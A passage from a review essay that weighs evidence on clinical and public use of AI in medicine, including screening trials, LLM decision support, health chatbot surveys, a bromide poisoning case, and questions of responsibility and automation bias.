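The benefit in everyday use may also be smaller than eight points. Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried AI for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it. The endoscopy unit didn't keep the system. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* suggests that AI helped only early in the day at the University of Montreal Hospital Center. Detection with AI was 49.9% in a doctor's first three procedures and 39.9% in later ones, while detection without AI stayed at around 40% all day. Doctors may have grown tired of the alerts. If so, patients later in the day lost the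 benefit of AI but were no worse off than patients without it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence about AI in everyday care comes from the large randomised trial of mammography in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results include interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

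| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but not statistically significantly so. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the finding by presenting the 12% reduction as established, as does the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

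The share of known cancers found at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant improvement. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, so many of the additional cancers would otherwise probably have come to light after the trial's follow-up, or never. Finding them raises the share found at screening even if it prevents no interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 355 known cancers in total, with the same 82 interval cancers, screening would have found 77% of them, and the improvement would have been less than half as large.

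Finding those cancers earlier could save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment. It is somewhat reassuring that screening with AI found a larger share of invasive cancers but not of in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The trial didn't compare radiologists' skill with and without AI, so they might have searched less carefully with it even though the programme as a whole found more cancers. It also didn't test how they performed without AI after getting used to it.

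The trial reflects some of the harm from wrong AI output, because its interval cancers include any that a radiologist missed after the software rated the mammogram low-risk. But the total of 82 doesn't show how many of these cancers a radiologist would have found without AI. To find out, researchers would need other radiologists to read the same mammograms without AI and without knowing which women later developed cancer.

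Studies elsewhere also support using AI in screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did AI alone. These results weaken the case for preserving radiologists' unaided skills in routine screening, but someone still needs to notice if the software starts to fail.

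### The earlier history of computer-aided mammography

American radiologists had used computer-aided detection (CAD), the forerunner of today's AI, in breast screening for years before researchers found that it didn't help. US regulators approved the first system in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Constance Lehman and colleagues, 2015) examined the work of 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. They detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

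Some of these radiologists read mammograms both with and without CAD, and they were significantly less likely to detect a cancer when they used it. Pesapane's team suspects that radiologists relied too much on CAD's marks, and this result fits that explanation. But the study didn't randomly assign mammograms to be read with CAD, so differences between clinics or patients could also be responsible. Either way, the radiologists did worse while using the software, so the result isn't evidence of deskilling.

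Modern AI is much more accurate than CAD was, and the Swedish trial is much stronger evidence of benefit than CAD had. CAD's history is a reason to keep measuring results after a system comes into general use, not to expect modern AI to fail.

### Language models in primary care

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI to study AI Consult, an LLM tool that gives clinicians feedback during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

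Fewer errors don't always lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without LLM support. Clinical officers treat patients but are not fully qualified doctors. Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this could be due to chance, as the results are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

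The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the AI did improve the quality of clinicians' notes and recommendations. There are several possible reasons why patients didn't clearly benefit. About 98% had no treatment failure even without AI, which left little room for improvement. Two weeks may be too short to see the benefit of better treatment for a long-term illness. The tool may also have improved what clinicians wrote more than the care they gave.

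Independent reviewers found no sign that the AI had endangered patients. This is evidence against widespread serious harm from over-reliance during the trial, but the trial lasted only 12 weeks. It also compared clinicians who had AI with those who didn't, so it can't show whether using AI made clinicians less able to work without it.

### When the language model is wrong

An average across many visits can hide how clinicians respond to an AI's mistakes. In the Kenyan records analyzed in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, clinicians left their notes unchanged after AI feedback in 62% of 1,469 visits, but they adopted its harmful recommendations, at least in part, more than half the time. One possible reason is that harmful advice often proposed a specific action, such as prescribing a drug, while much of the other feedback required no change.

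The feedback also made some visits safer. In 118 visits, the final notes fully removed a risk in the clinician's first version, compared with 67 visits in which clinicians adopted harmful advice. These counts don't show which group contained the more serious risks. A clinic could reasonably keep using such a tool while trying to reduce how often clinicians accept harmful advice.

Another trial found no sign that doctors copied an LLM's assessments, but its method was indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested PreA, a chatbot that assesses patients before they see a specialist. The researchers checked whether a computer could tell the notes of doctors who had received PreA's assessments from those of doctors who hadn't, and it did little better than guessing. They call this "compelling evidence" that doctors weren't directly adopting the AI's content.

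That conclusion is too strong. If PreA usually suggested what doctors would have written anyway, they could copy its suggestions and the notes would still look alike. A few copied mistakes would also barely change the overall pattern.

Clinics could learn more by recording what clinicians decide before they see the AI's output. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. Physicians who saw the same patients assessed the plans without knowing which ones had AI help.

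A clinic that kept such drafts for a year could see whether its staff's first plans got better or worse, and whether staff abandoned good plans when the AI was wrong. Worse first drafts wouldn't prove deskilling, because staff might put less effort into a draft when they know feedback is coming. If their plans were as good as before on days when they knew there would be no feedback, reduced vigilance would be the more likely explanation.

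## Members of the public who follow AI health advice

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 34% had used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults had used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, found in a poll that February and March that 32% had used AI for health advice in the past year. A later KFF poll (2026) put monthly use at 29% in May, up from 17% two years earlier.

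### Before a visit or instead of one

These totals include people taking very different risks. If someone asks a chatbot to explain a blood test the day before an appointment, a doctor can correct a wrong answer within hours, but perhaps nobody will correct a wrong answer given to a person who asks whether a chest pain matters and then stays at home.

Two surveys included direct questions about this difference. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults in late 2025. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) describes a survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026. The percentages below have different bases, so they are only roughly comparable.

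| | Use alongside a clinician | Use in place of a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| West Health (US) | 59% of recent users did research before seeing a doctor, and 56% did so afterwards | 14% of recent users skipped a visit because of what the AI told them |
| King's College London (UK) | 25% of all adults had used a chatbot in addition to contacting the health service | 15% of all adults had used one instead |
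| KFF (US) | 58% of those who asked about physical health later saw a clinician about it | 21% of all adults under 30 had asked about physical health and not followed up |

In both countries, more people use AI alongside a clinician than instead of one, but using it instead of one isn't rare. Young adults stand out in KFF's poll. Among them, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked but didn't follow up, which is more than half of those who asked.

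In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese convert the 14% in Gallup's survey into 14 million Americans who skipped a visit. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that about 66 million Americans had used AI for health advice. Fourteen per cent of 66 million is about nine million, and the 14% applies only to people who had used it in the past 30 days.

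In a UK survey, 21% of people who had used AI for health advice, or about 9% of all adults by the survey's counts, said they had decided against seeking professional help because of something a chatbot told them. But 76% of those users said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional help, so chatbots seem to steer people towards it more often than away from it.

Nobody knows how many of the skipped visits were mistakes, because the surveys didn't cover what happened to the people who stayed away. In the UK survey, 39% of users said one of their top reasons for asking AI was that they weren't sure a problem was serious enough for a GP. If a chatbot correctly tells someone with a cold to stay at home, the patient saves a morning and the GP can see someone else.

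There is even less evidence on whether people check AI health advice in other ways. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online, 63 of whom used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice and only 12 had cross-checked it, so at least 18 had followed it without cross-checking. Both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites. Yun and Bickmore interpret the lower rate of following as caution. They may be right, since people have little reason to check advice they don't plan to use, but 63 people are too few to tell.

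In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, compared with 51% of people who used it less often or never. KFF suggests this confidence may explain why few users of social media or AI verify what they find, but the poll's figures on verification cover only social media.

### Can laypeople tell a good answer from a bad one?

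The best-known experiment on this question suggests that people's confidence is misplaced. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine website and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy.

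In one experiment, 98 people tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. In another, 96 people imagined they were the patient and rated some of the answers without knowing the source. The scores below are out of 5, except in the first row.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
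| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would search for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. None of the differences in the last three rows was statistically significant.

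Shekar and colleagues conclude that low-accuracy answers are a danger to the public. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because an answer counted as low-accuracy even if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the other said "yes". The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers, and the same paper reports that physicians gave AI answers lower ratings when they knew the source. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing which was which, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The doctors' answers were therefore not a reliable benchmark, and laypeople who rated them no higher than the AI's low-accuracy answers may not have been very far wrong.

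Still, the answers were only about 40 to 50 words long, and a layperson who doesn't already know the facts can judge little more than whether such a short answer is clear. Participants found the AI answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors' answers.

Knowing the source makes some difference to how much people trust health advice. In a third experiment, 100 people read that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. They trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label didn't change their trust in low-accuracy ones. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, also describes experiments in which people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Like Shekar's participants, these people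 mostly reported what they intended to do, and they may act differently when they feel ill.

### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford on what people decide after a conversation with a chatbot. It involved 1,298 people in the UK and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

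| | LLMs alone, given the whole scenario | People using the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used LLMs did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group did what people already do at home.

Participants often left out symptoms that the scenario mentioned, so the LLM had less information than when the researchers tested it alone. A layperson may not know that a stiff neck matters when the complaint is a headache. An experiment described in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* also suggests that missing details are a problem for LLMs. ChatGPT-4.0 received incomplete questions like those people ask when diagnosing themselves, and expert and non-expert judges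 both considered the response correct in only 31% of 94 cases.

Under-reliance also contributed. The LLM mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as participants gave one in their final answers, so many people had a right answer on the screen and didn't use it. But the LLMs usually suggested several conditions, some of them wrong, and a participant without medical knowledge had no good way to choose, so this differs somewhat from a doctor rejecting good advice. Bean and colleagues also didn't ask participants for an answer before the conversation, which is needed to calculate RAIR and RSR.

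The experiment also shows how over-reliance could do harm. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One received advice from the LLM to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the second advice might have died, although a phone call to a health service could have corrected the mistake.

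The problems shown in the table's two rows need different remedies. Better conversations could in principle close most of the gap in naming conditions, because the LLMs nearly always named the condition correctly when they had all the facts. But even with all the facts, they chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time, so a user who described every symptom and followed the advice exactly would still have made many mistakes. For a patient, deciding whether to go to hospital usually matters more than naming the disease.

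The participants weren't ill. They read about symptoms they had never felt, which may have made them worse at describing the symptoms or less worried about a wrong decision. The LLMs also date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable.

### Newer systems that ask questions

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, blame most of the loss in the Oxford experiment on incomplete or inaccurate information from users. As a remedy, they tested having the AI interview the patient. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 Americans described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an AI agent built on Google's Gemini. The basic version let users decide what to mention, much as ordinary chatbots do. They instructed two other versions to gather the facts doctors learn to collect, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse. The last two versions chose their own questions.

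All four versions that asked questions were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. The agent's first five suggestions included the right diagnosis in 78% of cases with the doctors' questions and in 72% when the agent chose its own. That difference could be due to chance.

The agent also outperformed clinicians who read the same conversations and listed their own possible diagnoses. This comparison favours the AI somewhat, because the clinicians couldn't ask questions or see the patient. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the one participants said a clinician had given them. Only 1,228 participants reported one, and the clinicians in the comparison assessed 517 of these cases. Even so, the participants were real people with everyday illnesses, and the result is good evidence that an AI system can obtain much of the information that users leave out.

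But Breda and colleagues measured only whether the diagnosis appeared on the agent's list of five possibilities, not which one users believed or whether they went to a doctor. In the Oxford experiment, many people saw a relevant condition and still gave a wrong answer, and the agent's users could have the same difficulty.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) examined a less risky use of AI, preparing for a medical appointment. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app and compared an ordinary chatbot with two agents designed for this purpose. People who used the agents were more likely to feel ready for the visit and confident about what to ask than those who used the chatbot. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's, and about as safe. Participants answered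 a survey straight after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether their appointments went better.

Other tests of new models leave out the user. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) covers models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one message per case and no lay participants. The Oxford experiment showed that a model's score alone reveals little about the decisions people make with it. Researchers would need to repeat that experiment with newer models to find out whether the problem persists.

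### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), a report by physicians in Seattle, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid and had hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

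Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital. Bromide was once a common sedative, and doctors in the early twentieth century often saw the poisoning it causes.

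The physicians never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows what he asked or whether the reply told him that bromide was safe to eat. He had read that bromide could replace chloride, but the physicians thought this probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The chatbot could therefore have given him the idea, but this test doesn't show that it recommended bromide as food.

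If he did act on an answer about chemistry as though it were about diet, he and the chatbot misunderstood each other much as the Oxford participants and their LLMs did. He also over-relied on the answer, because he could have checked it with a short search for the effects of eating sodium bromide. He had studied nutrition at college, which may have given him enough confidence to experiment on himself but not enough knowledge to recognise the danger.

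A case report like this can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to look for, and sometimes suggest how it happened. It can't show how common the harm is or whether the patient would have been harmed without AI. The man with double vision, for example, might have stayed at home on his specialist's reassurance alone. Published cases are also a biased sample, because doctors write up the patient who poisoned himself rather than the one who went to hospital in time on a chatbot's advice.

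### How a patient's position differs from a clinician's

A clinician who doubts an AI answer can compare it with their training, examine the patient or order a test, but most patients cannot. They can look for another source, although *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* points out that online health information is often fragmented and inconsistent, and that searches can raise anxiety by highlighting severe or unlikely conditions. A chatbot combines such material into one coherent answer, which is easier to use but can hide the disagreement between sources that might have led the reader to ask a doctor.

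Patients have a stronger personal reason than clinicians to check AI advice, since they will suffer from any mistake themselves. They also have more freedom not to check, because an adult who decides to wait and see is mostly risking their own health, while a GP who sends an AI draft without reading it risks someone else's. Parents asking about a feverish child, and anyone who might have an infectious disease, have less of this freedom.

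The biggest difference is in the time and money needed to check an answer. In the earlier example, a GP could check a drafted reply in two minutes, but a patient may have to pay for an appointment and take time off work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's answer is wrong one time in ten. If seeing a doctor takes time and money equivalent to eight hours and catches 80% of errors, a visit is worthwhile only if avoiding the harm from an error is worth at least 100 hours. If the patient can instead ring a free nurse line for 20 minutes, and the nurse catches half of all errors, the threshold falls to less than seven hours. A patient with no quick and cheap way to check will sensibly tolerate more risk.

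Many users are in roughly that position. In KFF's first poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a clinician, and 18% said it was that they had no regular clinician or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29% and 38%. Gallup's survey found that 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. Even in the UK, where care is free, a quarter of users gave long waits for health services as a main reason.

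People without a doctor aren't necessarily over-relying on a chatbot when they follow its advice, because their only alternatives may be a search engine, a relative or nothing. The Oxford experiment suggests LLMs from 2024 were no better than what people already used. If newer systems that interview the user are better, people without a doctor could gain the most from them.

### Quick answers and delayed care

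Speed is the most common reason for asking AI about health. In KFF's first poll, 65% of users called it a major reason, and 36% said the same of being able to look things up privately. In the Pew survey, 18% of all adults used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Someone too embarrassed to describe a symptom to a doctor may at least learn from a chatbot that it needs treatment. This privacy is only from other people, though. In KFF's poll, 41% of users had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, while 77% of the public worried about the privacy of information given to AI tools.

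Users mostly think they benefit. In the Pew survey, 47% found chatbots' health information extremely or very helpful and only 5% found it unhelpful. In Gallup's survey, 46% said AI had made them more confident when talking to a clinician, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Patients who skip a test usually can't know that it was unnecessary, however, so skipping some of these tests may have delayed a diagnosis. Similarly, 11% said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, but this figure leaves out people who didn't recognise unsafe advice, and they are the people it harms most.

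Nobody has measured whether earlier diagnoses outweigh delayed ones. In Gallup's survey, 22% of recent users thought they had found a problem sooner and 14% had skipped a visit. If most of the skipped visits were for minor complaints, the public probably gains overall. But a few missed strokes or heart attacks could outweigh many early diagnoses of less serious conditions. To settle this, researchers would have to give some people access to a health chatbot, but not others, and follow both groups' medical records for months.

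The risk to an individual depends greatly on what happens after the conversation. Someone who asks about a lab result before an appointment can still find out from the doctor that the answer was wrong, as can someone who stays at home with a mild cough and sees a doctor if it gets worse. Unverified self-treatment is more dangerous because it adds a new risk and may continue for a long time before anyone else notices. The man who replaced his salt had three months in which a pharmacist or doctor could have warned him, but he didn't realise there was anything to ask.

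## Who feels responsible and who is held responsible

When a clinician follows bad AI advice and a patient is harmed, the patient may want somebody to answer for it. "Responsibility" can mean the clinician feeling responsible, whether the clinician deserves blame or credit (moral responsibility), or whether a court can make the clinician, the hospital or a manufacturer pay compensation (legal liability).

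A clinician can feel less responsible while the law holds them fully responsible. Suppose a GP signs an AI-drafted reply that doubles a patient's dose of a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds. The GP may feel that the software made the mistake, but a court would probably treat the signed reply as the GP's own. The reverse also happens when a doctor feels guilty for years about a death nobody could have prevented. Felt responsibility matters most for thoroughness. In the simple model of when a check is worth making, a GP who feels less answerable has less reason to read the draft before sending it, even if a court would later hold them responsible.

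### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may deserve blame for the harm a learning machine does. He started from the common view that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. For example, the engineers who design an ordinary infusion pump decide how it behaves, so they are responsible if it delivers the wrong dose, while a nurse who ignores the instructions is responsible for misusing it. But when a system learns its rules from data, neither its makers nor its users can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

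Blaming the AI would not help. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they do not understand moral norms, act consciously or assume responsibility. They think a responsibility gap opens in medicine when clinicians rely on algorithms they can't verify, because it is unclear whether the clinician or the developer is responsible for the decision.

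Matthias's condition may be too strict. A drug company can't predict which patients will have a rare side effect, but it deserves blame if it sells the drug without testing it properly. Similarly, a hospital can't predict a program's next mistake, but it can measure how often the program is wrong and decide whether to use it. Many medical AI systems stop learning before they go on sale, which makes them easier to test. So someone often deserves blame, but it may be the people who chose the software more than the doctor who used it.

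Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, was more concerned that blame falls on the nearest human. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand in such conditions, lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

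Elish's argument fits some clinical AI tools better than others. A doctor who must approve a risk score with no way to check it has formal responsibility but almost no control. But the radiologist who missed the dislocated shoulder had the X-rays on the screen and could have seen the dislocation on a second look. Blaming that radiologist would not be scapegoating, even if the software's mark contributed to the mistake. Clinicians can also be at fault for ignoring AI. Omeljančiuk and colleagues write that if good evidence shows a tool reduces errors at some task, refusing to use it without a reason is a failure of professional responsibility.

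### What clinicians and nursing students say

Most clinicians in interview studies say that responsibility stays with them. For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 health professionals in cancer care and one expert in medical AI research. Several firmly believed that clinicians must answer for decisions they make with AI. One said that if a patient receives a wrong interpretation, "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". A few thought it was still unclear who should answer for an AI's mistake.

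Clinicians can agree that checking is their job, but some of them still don't do it. In the same interviews, a few participants had noticed colleagues over-relying on AI, either because they trusted it more than their own judgement or because it was so easy to click and move on. One said that some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision". Participants also said that clinicians who were anxious about using AI at first could later become uneasy if it had not reviewed an exam.

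*Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* (Ancillotti, Grauman and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten doctors from six European countries. Most agreed that responsibility stays with doctors and their teams. A Dutch doctor said it was up to doctors to decide whether an AI system was good enough and to check its output, because the company that makes it isn't the doctor. Others thought developers, or whoever imposes the tools, might share the responsibility. A French doctor expected that "it will be very difficult to feel as responsible as they are today" once a bot takes part in decisions.

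That remark describes the weaker sense of responsibility that critics fear, but it was one person's prediction about other doctors. The interviews took place between May 2023 and January 2024, and the participants mostly discussed AI they expected to use.

Some students have similar fears. *Nursing Students' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (Dagcan Sahin and Yildirim, 2026) reports interviews with 14 students in Türkiye who already used AI. One worried that students who trust AI too much may "gradually relegate their own responsibilities to the background", which could lead to neglect of patients. He also said that AI corrected his misconceptions and helped him give better care. Another student said she always reviewed AI-generated text because it could be wrong.

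These interviews can't show that AI makes clinicians feel less responsible, because nobody measured how responsible the same people felt without it. Few professionals would tell an interviewer that they feel less responsible for their patients, so the widespread view that responsibility stays with clinicians may partly reflect what they think they ought to say. Reports of careless colleagues are also ambiguous, because a reviewer who clicks and moves on may feel fully responsible but have 40 more scans to read.

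### What the public fears

Many members of the public worry that doctors will over-rely on AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) reports an online survey of 524 US adults conducted in November 2025. In the survey, 81% said they were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI for diagnosis without critically questioning its results. For a complex diagnosis, 63% would most trust a doctor working from their own expertise alone, 27% a doctor who decides first and then consults AI, and 8% a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis.

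The question about concern is close to leading, since few people would say they are unconcerned about doctors who fail to think critically. The sample also came from a commercial panel of volunteers. About 65% were men, only 4% were under 30, and 60% had household incomes of at least $100,000.

Another result casts doubt on how carefully people answered. All 524 respondents answered a question about how their doctor had reacted when they discussed information from AI about their symptoms, and 91% chose one of the listed reactions. In the Pew survey, however, only about a third of American adults had used a chatbot for health at all, so many of Kirchberger's respondents may have described a conversation they never had.

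*Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption* (Pruski, Woolley and Withers, 2025) surveyed 179 members of the public and 130 health professionals in Wales, all volunteers. Respondents placed great importance on keeping humans in control of care, even if this made it slower, and on evidence that the technology works.

These opinions matter because patients may avoid a hospital they don't trust. But they are not evidence that doctors over-rely on AI, or that patients would be safer if doctors worked alone. A woman who insisted on two radiologists and no AI might feel safer but, judging by the large Swedish screening trial, be slightly worse off.

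### Feeling less in control beside a machine

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids may weaken users' sense of moral agency, which could erode accountability. Experiments can test the effect on people's sense of responsibility more directly.

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, ran two online experiments with 123 and 102 people. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points if they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red before anyone stopped it. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a program with a smiling face that could also stop the circle. In the second experiment, Bobby sometimes only watched. After each round, participants rated how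 much control they had felt over the outcome.

The researchers also used an indirect measure of agency, the sense of having caused something. People tend to perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is, which psychologists call temporal binding. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought had passed between a tone and the circle's change of colour. A shorter estimate supposedly indicates a stronger sense of agency.

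| | Alone | Bobby only watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated control out of 100, first experiment | 69 | – | 63 |
| Rated control out of 100, second experiment | 72 | 70 | 62 |
| Estimated interval ÷ real interval, first experiment | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
| Estimated interval ÷ real interval, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when Bobby could act, even though the analysis included only rounds in which they had stopped the circle themselves. Bobby's mere presence made no significant difference to their ratings. But the indirect measure changed in the opposite direction, which would suggest a stronger sense of agency with Bobby.

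The fall in rated control is more convincing than the temporal binding result. Le and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether temporal binding measures agency at all, and other experiments with computer partners conflict with theirs. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment in which binding disappeared when people worked with a computer. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding reflected the sense of agency in pairs of people but not when a person worked with a computer.

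Even the result on control is weak evidence about medicine. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, writes that participants felt less responsible, but they rated their control rather than their responsibility, and only points were at stake. A surgeon may feel they had little control over an operation's outcome and still feel responsible for the patient.

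The effect may not be specific to AI. Burke's thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, describes three experiments in which participants rated their control lower when they worked with a partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a computer. A second opinion from a doctor might therefore have the same effect as one from software. If the result applies in clinics, it may matter more for AI that acts on its own, such as a program that books follow-up tests, than for AI that only gives advice.

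### When people know they must answer for the result

If feeling less responsible makes people careless, holding them accountable should make them more careful. Some early evidence came from Skitka's flight-simulator experiments with students. *Automation* reports that those who agreed that the automated aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both omission and commission. This is only a correlation among 39 students, who filled in a questionnaire after the task, so some may have realised they had paid little attention and described that as leaving the job to the aid.

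In a later experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Each person may have relied on the other, though one member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students identifying enemies in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

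Professionals may respond differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable did not significantly change how they performed in a simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already have a strong or weak sense of responsibility that an experimenter's instructions can't do much to change. It's also possible that careful pilots check more for other reasons and then describe themselves as accountable.

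### Four ways of assigning responsibility to physicians

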